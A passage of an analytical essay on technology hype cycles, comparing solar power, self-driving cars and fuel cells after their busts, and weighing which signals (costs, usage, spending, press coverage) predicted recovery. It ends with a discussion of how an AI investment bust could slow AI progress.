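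AI has been an awkward case for the model from the beginning. Linden and Fenn classed it as a phoenix, a technology that repeatedly rises and falls, and named expert systems among the AI technologies of the 1980s that survived only in niches. They thought such technologies might re-emerge but did not say when. Gartner now draws a separate chart for AI each year. In *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, it described attention moving from the hype around generative AI to the foundations companies need to use AI at scale.

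Gartner's (2026) summary of its 2026 chart, published on 1 October, describes the chart's themes but doesn't give the technologies' positions on the curve. Companies have become less worried about what generative AI models can do and more worried about whether applications built on them are reliable and pay for themselves. Gartner named AI observability, meaning tools that detect silent failures and plausible but wrong answers, as one of the chart's most consequential developments. The market for these tools is still immature.

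According to the same summary, only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, but more than 60% expect to within two years. Linden and Fenn put adoption at 5% at the foot of the slope and 30% at the plateau, so 17% would place agents partway up the slope. Yet Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks, and it associates cancellations on that scale with the trough. The figures could both be right, since an organisation counts as having deployed agents if it uses them for one task, and it can cancel several projects while keeping another. But they imply different positions on the curve, so they can't both be used to place agents on it. The cancellation forecast has a number and a date, so it should be possible to check it by early 2028, unlike a technology's position on the curve.

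## Solar power, self-driving cars and fuel cells after disappointment

A recovery rate shows little of what a trough looks like to the people in it. Solar power, self-driving cars and hydrogen fuel cells each attracted a wave of investment before many investors or commentators gave up on them, and they have fared very differently since. For each, we examine what collapsed, what forecasters said next, what the measurements showed at the time, and what then happened.

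### The clean-technology bust

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies hoping to resell them at a large profit within a few years, turned to clean energy in 2006. Oil and gas prices were rising, governments were offering subsidies, and several solar manufacturers had just gone public at high valuations. In 2007 John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins said that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". According to Clean Energy Trust, which supports clean-energy start-ups, first-round investment rose from $123 million in 16 new companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion in more than 100 in 2008. From 2009 investors backed barely 25 new companies a year.

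Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016) found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* that venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the companies funded after 2007 returned less than their first-round investors had put in. Venture capitalists expect 80% to 90% of early investments to fail and rely on a few huge successes to cover the losses, but clean technology had too few of these successes. Start-ups developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned about a sixth of the money invested in them, while those selling energy software returned about three and a half times the amount invested.

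The failure rate also depends on Gaddy and colleagues' assumption that a company was worthless if it had raised no money for three years. About nine in ten of the companies in the data, which also cover medical and software start-ups, had neither closed nor given investors a chance to sell by the end of 2014. The assumption is reasonable for a fund that has to pay back its own investors within a decade, but it means that "failed" often describes a company that was still operating.

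Cheaper panels were one cause of the losses in solar power. Nanosolar, Solyndra and Miasole were developing panels made from a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, which were expected to be lighter and cheaper to make than ordinary silicon ones. While they struggled to mass-produce them, Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that the price of silicon panels fell from roughly $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to less than $1 by the end of 2012. Solyndra, which had received $500 million in federal loan guarantees, went bankrupt.

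A glut can push prices below cost for a while without any improvement in the technology, but prices should recover once the weakest manufacturers close. Many solar manufacturers did close or become insolvent, including two whose share sales had excited venture capitalists in 2005. Q-Cells of Germany filed for insolvency in 2012, and Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary followed in 2013. Yet panels kept getting cheaper, and by 2024 they cost around ten cents a watt. There was another glut then, so some of the latest fall may not last, but a glut can't account for most of a fall of more than 95% over 16 years.

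An investor who took the bankruptcies as bad news about solar power therefore drew the opposite of the correct conclusion. Some large energy companies left the business around this time. Shell announced in 2009 that it would not invest in wind and solar power, and BP left the solar industry in 2011. These decisions may have been sound, because making panels was a poor business even as sales grew.

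Gaddy and colleagues argued that venture capital was the wrong way to pay for new energy hardware, which often needs factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars and takes longer to develop than the three to five years that most funds will wait. But they warned against concluding from the losses that new materials were hopeless.

### Why official solar forecasts were too low

The best-known forecasts of solar power come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, the solar capacity installed each year falls steadily, to 90 gigawatts in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed well over 400 gigawatts in 2024.

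The agency had been making much the same mistake for years. The researcher Auke Hoekstra maintains a graph that compares the agency's successive projections with actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes each projection in the graph as starting from the latest, higher level of installations and then staying roughly flat.

pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes an examination of the IEA's outlooks since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated solar power's growth. The IEA presents its scenarios as the consequences of particular policies, not as predictions. Governments may have done more for solar power than the main scenario assumed, but that defence is less convincing when the more ambitious scenarios were also far too low.

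The IEA's forecasts were too low before the clean-technology boom and still too low in 2018, long after the bust, so the bust does not explain this caution. The agency also kept expecting almost no growth after many years of growth, which is unlike the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found among stock analysts.

Some of the gap came from assumptions about financing rather than panels. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* explains that the agency's 2020 outlook revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and that this alone significantly raised its expectations for renewable energy. A few months later, the agency raised its forecasts of near-term growth by another 25%. A more recent outlook projected so much new solar power that coal-fired generation would fall steeply by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling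 by 2030, IEA data reveals*.

Therefore, although experts were too pessimistic about solar power after its bust, the case is weak evidence that the bust caused their pessimism.

### Self-driving cars in 2022

Self-driving cars fit the usual story better, because opinion changed within months. In January 2022 General Motors, the Chinese carmaker Geely and the driving-technology developer Mobileye all promised that people would be able to buy their own self-driving cars within the decade, perhaps as soon as 2024. By late October, shares in Aurora, another developer, had fallen about 80% since the start of the year, and Intel had listed Mobileye on the stock market at less than half the $50 billion valuation it had reportedly wanted.

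On 26 October 2022, Ford announced the closure of Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned with Volkswagen. Argo had more than 2,000 employees that July and had considered going public only 18 months before it closed. Naughton and Raymunt (2022) reported in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* that Argo could not find other investors and that Ford would write off $2.7 billion.

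Ford's executives were careful about what they forecast. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". John Lawler, the finance chief, said Ford would wait more than five years for a return on its investment. Doug Field, who ran product development, called a robotaxi that could cope with a dense city "harder than putting a man on the moon", but gave no date. In its *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Ford estimated that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in cars that can drive themselves under defined conditions, and that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. It still expected the technology to have a big effect on its business eventually.

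The press was gloomier. Oreskovic (2022) published *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* a week before Argo closed. The day after Ford's announcement, Etherington (2022), in *It’s time to admit self-driving cars aren’t going to happen*, predicted that they would not become widespread "in our lifetimes". Etherington had previously been very optimistic about self-driving cars, but thought that the evidence against them had been building for years and now outweighed the evidence for them.

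That evidence consisted largely of missed deadlines and business failures. In the same months, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars. It was giving about 10,000 rides a week in early 2023, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Human Progress. This was tiny compared with what had been promised, and an observer could reasonably have dismissed it as an expensive demonstration.

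### Waymo's growth

Waymo counted more than 700,000 trips in the first eleven months of 2023 (Waymo, 2023), more than 4 million in 2024 (Waymo, 2024) and 15 million in 2025 (Waymo, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth*, 2025). Trips grew about fivefold in one year and nearly fourfold in the next.

More recent weekly figures suggest a slowdown. Waymo passed 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*). It reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 less than a year later (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In mid-November 2026, the figure was still "more than half a million" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Companies usually announce large round numbers as soon as they reach them, so the weekly total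 has probably not risen far since the spring.

The cars also have a good safety record. Waymo calculated that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have been. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, looked at all the crashes in four cities that a person would typically report to the police, and found a reduction of 68% per mile (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The two figures need not match because they cover different kinds of crash, and the IIHS figure matters more because Waymo did not produce it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's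 cars from miles driven in earlier versions.

Average crash rates also don't capture the problem that took Waymo off the freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. There were no collisions or injuries. But on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

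It had already stopped them once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and had brought them back gradually from late July. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's changes. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still fail repeatedly in a situation that most human drivers handle easily. Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets. Reimer prefers to call them "highly automated" because remote staff can help when a car gets into difficulty.

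### Which self-driving forecasts have held up

Several forecasts from the boom and the trough, along with two more recent ones from Waymo, can now be compared with events.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Motors, Geely and Mobileye, January 2022: people able to buy self-driving cars this decade, perhaps by 2024 | Unmet in 2024; the decade has three years left |
| Lawler, October 2022: more than five years before Ford sees a return on full self-driving | Ford left the field; Waymo's division still makes heavy losses |
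| Etherington, October 2022: self-driving cars not widespread in our lifetimes | Still open; Waymo serves 15 American cities |
| Waymo, December 2025: on course for 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026 | More than 500,000 in mid-November |
| Waymo, February 2026: expansion into more than 20 additional cities during 2026 | From six American metropolitan areas to 15 American cities by the end of October |

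Etherington's headline was wrong if read literally, but the prediction in the article is almost impossible to score, because proving it right would take decades and Waymo is still far too small to prove it wrong. Even so, the prediction would have badly misled a reader in 2022 who wanted to know whether the public would be hailing driverless taxis across San Francisco a year later.

Ford's view of the finances has held up better. Waymo belongs to a division of Alphabet called Other Bets. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division took in $372 million and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was only 8% higher than a year earlier, although Waymo was giving many more rides. The division includes other businesses, so these figures do not show how much Waymo itself earned or lost. But even if all the revenue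 were Waymo's, investors' February valuation of $126 billion would be more than 80 times its annual sales, so they are again paying for a forecast about the distant future.

Many of Waymo's competitors did not recover. Argo no longer exists. Of the three companies that Contrary Research lists as having launched major robotaxi services in the United States, General Motors' Cruise has suspended its service, and Tesla's is newer than Waymo's. An investor who bought shares in a range of self-driving companies in 2021 could have been right that the technology would work and still have lost most of the money.

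Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, could pay for years of losses, which may explain why the 2022 trough did so little to slow Waymo. It also means we can learn less from Waymo about technologies that depend on outside money. Waymo is now more exposed to a loss of outside funding. Alphabet still backs it, but Hong notes that it is relying more on outside investors and lenders, and in October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

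### Fuel cells after the hype

A fuel cell makes electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen from the air. Around 2000, companies hoped to heat and power buildings with stationary fuel cells and to put smaller ones in cars. Excitement in the German-speaking press peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 120 articles about the technology, compared with 170 about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997.

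Expectations of stationary fuel cells then fell sharply. In 2002 Siemens and its partners gave up a large demonstration project because nobody sold the small gas turbine it required. One-off conferences on the subject became less common after 2002, a year after newspaper coverage declined. But companies and laboratories kept developing the cells much as before. Their hopes for the technology had shrunk, but the broader visions that justified it, such as a hydrogen economy, remained popular. Regular conference series and public programmes left over from the boom also gave researchers reasons to continue. From 2003 the European Union assigned an extra €2.8 billion to two large hydrogen projects.

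Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, traced how different kinds of organisation contributed to the hype and responded to the disappointment. They found that some were more sensitive than others to the change in expectations. A count of newspaper articles would have hidden these differences and made the technology look far more abandoned than it was.

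This continuing work did not lead to a comeback for fuel cells in cars, though an optimist in 2005 could have seen it as a sign that one was coming. In the late 1990s Daimler spoke of selling hydrogen cars in 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors made similar announcements. Toyota did not start selling its Mirai, one of the first hydrogen cars that ordinary customers could buy, until December 2014. Up to 2024, annual worldwide sales of hydrogen vehicles, including buses and lorries, had never been much above 20,000. Drivers bought more than 10 million battery-electric cars in 2024.

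Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, described a hydrogen community that struggled to raise research money after a decade of hype, especially from private sources. Its members felt that their own earlier promises were partly to blame. Investors who turned them down because they expected hydrogen cars not to sell in large numbers would have been right for well over a decade. Low expectations were less accurate for stationary fuel cells, which have found some buyers, including Japanese households.

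Hydrogen cars work well enough to drive every day, but they lost to battery-electric cars, which improved faster. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) describes how fuel cell policy had to adapt as expectations of battery-electric cars rose. Much the same had happened to thin-film solar start-ups, which had to compete with silicon panels that kept getting cheaper. Measured progress in a technology is therefore not enough to predict its adoption, because buyers care whether it is better or cheaper than the alternative.

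Hydrogen cars also need a network of filling stations, which nobody wants to build until there are cars to use them. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compared hydrogen cars with hybrids, which can use ordinary petrol stations, and concluded that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. Besides being a guess about engineering, Daimler's date could help persuade fuel companies and governments to invest. Forecasts like that deserve less trust than forecasts from people who gain nothing by being believed.

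### What three chosen cases can show

Solar power spread after 2012 despite heavy losses for investors, so such losses don't mean a technology has failed. Hydrogen cars show that a technology won't necessarily come back just because people keep working on it.

Solar power, self-driving cars and fuel cells cannot show how often technologies recover, because their outcomes were already known when they were chosen. A different three could have given three recoveries or none. Even three technologies drawn at random would be too few for a useful estimate. If two of them recovered, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate would run from about 9% to 99%.

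The result also depends on how broadly each technology is defined. Solar power recovered, but thin-film panels from Silicon Valley did not. Hydrogen cars did not recover either, while electric cars, a category that could include them because a fuel cell drives an electric motor, became a mass market. An investor who judged electric cars by Better Place would have missed Tesla. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a network of charging points, then went bankrupt in the clean-technology bust.

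Forecasters should have watched the price of solar panels, which was public and fell throughout the bust. Ride counts were less useful for forecasting self-driving cars. Waymo's 10,000 rides a week in early 2023 later grew fiftyfold, but Cruise was also running driverless taxis in San Francisco that year, and an outsider could not have told from ride counts alone which service would still be operating in 2026.

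## Which measurements separated progress from sentiment

To be useful after a bust, a measurement has to be available at the time and differ between technologies that will recover and those that won't. A fall in share prices can't distinguish them, because every speculative bust includes one. Unit costs have the best evidence behind them. During the clean-technology bust, the price of solar panels was a better guide to solar power than the bankruptcies of the firms that made them, though one case does not show that costs are a good guide in general.

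### How predictable are costs?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how well someone could have forecast a technology's cost from its own past costs and nothing else. They began with a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year, and added random shocks:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n is the shock in a given year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year shifts the whole later path, and the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

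The forecast continues the average change of the last m years from today's cost. If a cost has halved in five years, the forecast is that it will halve again in the next five. This goes wrong because shocks pile up and because the recent average misstates the true drift. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, as a multiple of the squared noise in a single year, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

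The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. With only five yearly changes as data, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times one year's noise at one year ahead, 8 times at ten years and 14 times at twenty. With 33 years of data, the ten-year error drops to less than 4 times one year's noise.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they forecast later costs from the previous five changes and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that,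 the model fitted well. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

In 2013 solar panels cost 82 cents a watt. Farmer and Lafond's model predicted that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030. Its settings imply a median of about 27 cents for 2024 and a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.24. The price fell much faster than the trend predicted, to around 10 cents in 2024. The range included that price, but its top was 20 times its bottom, so an investor could not have planned much around it.

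The sample makes forecasting look easier than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were industrial chemicals, plastics and metals. Farmer and Lafond also tested whether costs keep falling, not whether a technology wins back its users and investors after a bust.

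The main alternative to extrapolating cost over time is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting cost on 62 technologies and found that the experience curve forecast best, with Moore's law, a trend over time, close behind. The choice between these two rarely matters much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

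Cost forecasts based on time and those based on cumulative production could diverge after a bust. Suppose a technology's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. If a bust freezes yearly production at its current level, the next doubling takes nearly three years and the one after that almost six. A forecast based on time would still have the cost falling 20% every two years. Someone forecasting costs after a bust therefore needs to know whether yearly production is still growing. In solar, it kept growing even as manufacturers went bankrupt.

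### Experts against formulas

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared formulas of this kind with expert elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range of likely future costs. They checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen.

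The formulas' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre that took part in the comparison. Each method also gave a range that was supposed to contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, so the experts were overconfident.

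For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were also too high. The elicitations that Meng and colleagues collected date from 2007 to 2016, a period that includes the clean-technology bust. Gloom about the bust can't explain all of the experts' error, because formulas fitted to past costs also gave forecasts that were too high. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. At most, sentiment could explain the amount by which the experts' error exceeded the formulas' error, and ordinary overconfidence might explain that too. Meng and colleagues also warned that results from six related technologies in one decade cannot show that formulas beat experts in general.

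Wind experts were also too pessimistic about costs. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, found that by 2019–20 costs had fallen further than even the low-cost estimates to which experts gave a 10% probability in a 2015 survey. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have underestimated the decline, because the cost of onshore wind was falling with each doubling of cumulative capacity two to four times as fast as it had over the long term. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. It is too early to say whether that revision was a proper correction or an overreaction to good news.

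Forecasts for batteries were even further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries. Together, these forecasts suggested that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024.

Formulas need a cost history, which a young technology does not have, but experts can assess its design instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be customised, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried it on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is promising but not conclusive, because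 a wide range overlaps easily with actual costs.

### Whether and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine attributes of forecasts about events in many technologies. Only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. The research was part of a project for the US Defense Department that began with 310 forecasts. By 2012, an extension of the project had collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

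Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will occur, since the events they predicted were the most likely to have happened, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. However, the two groups forecast different events, and the experts may have chosen safer ones, so these results are an uncertain basis for asking experts whether a technology will recover and using a trend line to estimate how soon.

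Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. If technology forecasts had generally been optimistic, the high forecasts of internet traffic in 2001 would have needed no special explanation.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) questioned how much anyone can learn from such collections and was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as a benchmark. The score expected from random guessing is obvious for a question with two possible answers, but most long-range forecasts are not set up that way, so nobody can say how hard they were.

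### Use, spending and survival

Volume of use is closer than cost to what most people mean by a technology's success, but it is easy to measure badly. Odlyzko quotes a story about the "traffic takers" British railway promoters hired in the 1840s. One of them counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed there would be as many every day of the year, doubled or trebled the result to allow for development, and calculated that sheep alone would earn the proposed line 15%.

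Internet companies had more data but did not always do better. In May 2000 the chief scientist of UUNET, a large carrier, spoke of consistent tenfold growth each year, while his slides showed the American network growing about sevenfold. Both figures measured capacity, not traffic. Odlyzko extrapolated the tenfold rate back to mid-1994 and found that UUNET would then have had the equivalent of about 2,000 miles of basic 1.5-megabit line, not enough for a single line from New York to Los Angeles.

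Internet carriers kept their traffic figures secret, but Odlyzko had better data from universities and academic networks. Traffic at large, well-connected institutions usually doubled every year, though some reported growth of only 30% to 40%. There was less to measure during the AI winters because much of the AI in use was built into other products, such as cheque readers.

Spending is harder to fake, since customers have to pay. But it is price multiplied by quantity, so it can stagnate while use soars if prices fall. Odlyzko estimated in 2002 that Americans spent about $15 billion a year on internet connections, excluding households and web hosting. At market prices, carrying all the traffic on the country's backbones would have cost about $2 billion. An analyst who looked only at the backbones might have concluded that the internet was a tiny business. Most of the money was spent at the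 edges of the network, on connections to customers.

Falling sales were a fair measure of expert systems as a product but had no bearing on neural networks. Spending reflects demand for the product people are buying, but a technology in a slump may return as a different product.

Company survival takes longer to measure than usage and mostly reflects competition. Internet traffic had already shown that people were not leaving the internet before anyone could count which dot-coms had lasted through 2004. As in solar manufacturing, a wave of closures is good evidence that investors will lose money but poor evidence about whether people will keep using the technology.

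### Researchers, papers and the press

Scientists might be less prone to swings in sentiment than investors. In *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) tested whether citation patterns among researchers could give early warning of a bust. They started with influential papers, such as the 1994 description of the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models). They then collected the papers that cited them, and the papers that cited those, and used them to build a network of authors for each year from 1994 to 2001 and from 2017 to 2024.

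In the dot-com years, the clusters of authors who cite one another shrank and became more equal in size, and the network grew denser. In the AI years, the clusters grew, the number of collaborations rose steeply and the network became less dense. Among 285,773 AI-era authors, 1,964 (under 1%) had a position in the network like that of the most influential dot-com authors. Chelikavada and Bennett thought this might be an early sign of hype but called it inconclusive. They had defined "influential" as the top 1% of the dot-com network, so some such group was likely to appear with or without hype.

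Chelikavada and Bennett also trained a program on market data from the dot-com years, including a measure of expected volatility and the number of companies going public. It learned to label months as before the bubble, build-up or burst. Applied to the AI era, it labelled 2020 and 2021 as a build-up and 2023 as a burst, though no AI bust happened that year. When given the main share indices, the program could not pick out coherent phases. They concluded that the dot-com patterns do not carry over to AI, and that either there is no AI bubble or it has a form nobody has seen before.

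Neither possibility follows from the data, because a program given data from only one bust can't identify what busts have in common. Even the dot-com pattern is uncertain, because each era supplies only eight yearly values, and a correlation across eight values must be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the six dot-com trends that Chelikavada and Bennett report, only the growing equality of cluster sizes meets that threshold. They acknowledge that scientific publishing has changed since the 1990s, which would undermine the comparison even with more data.

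Simple counts of researchers can also mislead. During the AI winters, some researchers relabelled their work, which made the field look smaller than it was. Fuel cell laboratories stayed busy even though hydrogen cars were not widely adopted.

Attention from the press and prominent experts is the easiest signal to obtain and among the worst. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked. Only four had exceeded $10 billion in sales, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked had done so, three of them passing $100 billion. Funk attributed this partly to the magazine's emphasis on scientific advances as the source of new products. An older list did only a little better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can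 Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

These lists reflect optimism, so they do not show that pessimistic coverage is equally unreliable. When enthusiasm for each technology was lowest, the press was right about hydrogen cars but wrong about self-driving cars.

| Signal | Available at the time? | Internet | AI | Energy | How it misled |
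|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and performance | Often, if someone was measuring | Bandwidth prices collapsed | Speech recognition improved through the winter | Solar panels kept getting cheaper | A glut also lowers prices; a rival may improve faster |
| Volume of use | Partly; carriers kept theirs secret | Traffic about doubled yearly | Little to count in the winters | Solar installations rose; hydrogen cars stayed rare | People counted capacity as use |
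| Customers' spending | Yes, in company accounts | Grew more slowly than traffic | Expert-system sales collapsed | Solar sales grew while makers lost money | Falling prices hide rising use |
| Survival of firms | Only after some years | About half of one dot-com sample survived | Expert-system start-ups failed | Leading solar makers failed | Competition kills firms in healthy industries |
| Researchers and papers | Yes, with a delay | No pattern that carried over to AI | Conference attendance fell | Fuel cell research continued | Relabelling; research that outlives its market |
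| Media mentions | At once | Some called it a fad | Mentions of AI fell for years | Fuel cell coverage collapsed | They follow the mood |
| Share prices | At once | Fell 78% | Fell in November 2025 as models improved | Solar shares collapsed | Every bust has a fall |

Cost and performance best separated progress from sentiment, followed by volume of use. Either kind of measurement would have kept an observer from dismissing the internet in 2002 or solar power in 2012. To judge hydrogen cars correctly, the observer would also have needed to track batteries.

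### How much one signal should change a forecast

Even a good signal moves a forecast less than people tend to expect. Take the rough base rate of 40% for recovery from a trough, and suppose that costs keep falling through the trough in 80% of recoveries and 30% of failures. Out of 100 technologies, 40 recover, 32 of them with falling costs, and 60 fail, 18 of them with falling costs. So 32 of the 50 technologies with falling costs recover, or 64%. Of the 50 whose costs don't keep falling, 8 recover, or 16%.

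The 80% and 30% are illustrative. None of the tests described above measured either figure, because none followed a set of technologies from a bust to a recovery or a failure. The result depends heavily on the second figure, the share of failures in which costs kept falling, which success stories leave out. If that share were 60%, the signal would raise the chance of recovery from 40% only to 47%. The base rate matters less. If it were 50% instead of 40%, the original figures would give a 73% chance of recovery.

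A second signal with the same record would raise the probability from 64% to 83% if it were independent of the first. Falling costs and rising production are not independent, because cheaper products sell better and, on an experience curve, higher production lowers costs further. A forecaster who counts them as separate evidence will become too confident.

### Signals chosen after the fact

An obvious objection is that the outcomes were known before anyone drew up the table, and a measurement that fits a handful of cases is easy to find. If some of six technologies recovered, a yes-or-no signal as random as a coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. Someone who tries 50 such signals has a better than even chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly. It is easy to come up with 50 signals, because cost alone can be measured per unit or per task, before or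 after inflation, and over three years or ten.

The objection defeats any claim that the table proves something about share prices or conference attendance. It is weaker against cost trends, because Farmer and Lafond made every forecast their data allowed, using only earlier figures, rather than picking the ones that had worked. Their results still show only that past cost trends give some information about future costs. The claim that these trends also predict recovery after a bust rests on a few cases that people already knew about.

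A fair test would have to begin before the outcomes are known. Researchers would select every technology that met a fixed rule, such as funding falling by half within two years, and track each one by its function rather than its name, so that relabelling could not hide it. On a set date, they would record the value of every signal, with its source and exact definition, and then give a probability of recovery by a stated year. They would also have to define recovery, because vague terms can make a forecast impossible to judge. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

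The test would also need a baseline, which could be the 40% figure applied to every technology. If forecasts that used the signals did not beat that baseline, the signals would be worthless. Someone other than the forecasters would have to commit to scoring the results. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check them.

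About 50 technologies might be enough to test a signal. If 20 recovered and 30 failed, and the signal appeared in 80% of the recoveries and 30% of the failures, the 95% ranges for the true rates would be roughly 58% to 92% and 17% to 48%. These ranges do not overlap, so the signal would have shown some value, though its exact strength would still be uncertain.

This approach is slow because some recoveries take two decades. A faster version could use old records, as Farmer and Lafond did. Researchers would choose the busts from funding data by a set rule and take each signal only from documents written before the outcome. They would still know how solar power turned out, but if the list were long, they probably wouldn't know what happened to most of the technologies on it.

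## How an AI bust would change AI timelines

Internet traffic kept growing through the dot-com crash partly because the networks it needed had already been built. AI progress depends much more on continued spending, because companies improve their models largely by using more computing power each year. Outside investors and lenders pay for much of that computing power, so a bust could slow AI's progress as well as damage its reputation.

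The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation of models. The computing used in training has grown about fivefold a year. If companies earn too little from their investment, they may cut it sharply, and progress would then depend more on better methods.

The leftovers of an AI bust would also be less useful than those of the telecoms bust. Much of the cost of a fibre network goes on digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School says that companies expect AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years, and that the specialised chips in them are poor at most other work. Carlota Perez does not think AI data centres are the kind of infrastructure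 that earlier booms left behind, and compares them to "very expensive steel plants". But the equipment would have some value while it lasted, because anyone who still had money after a crash could buy computing power very cheaply and use it for AI.

### Shares can fall without spending falling

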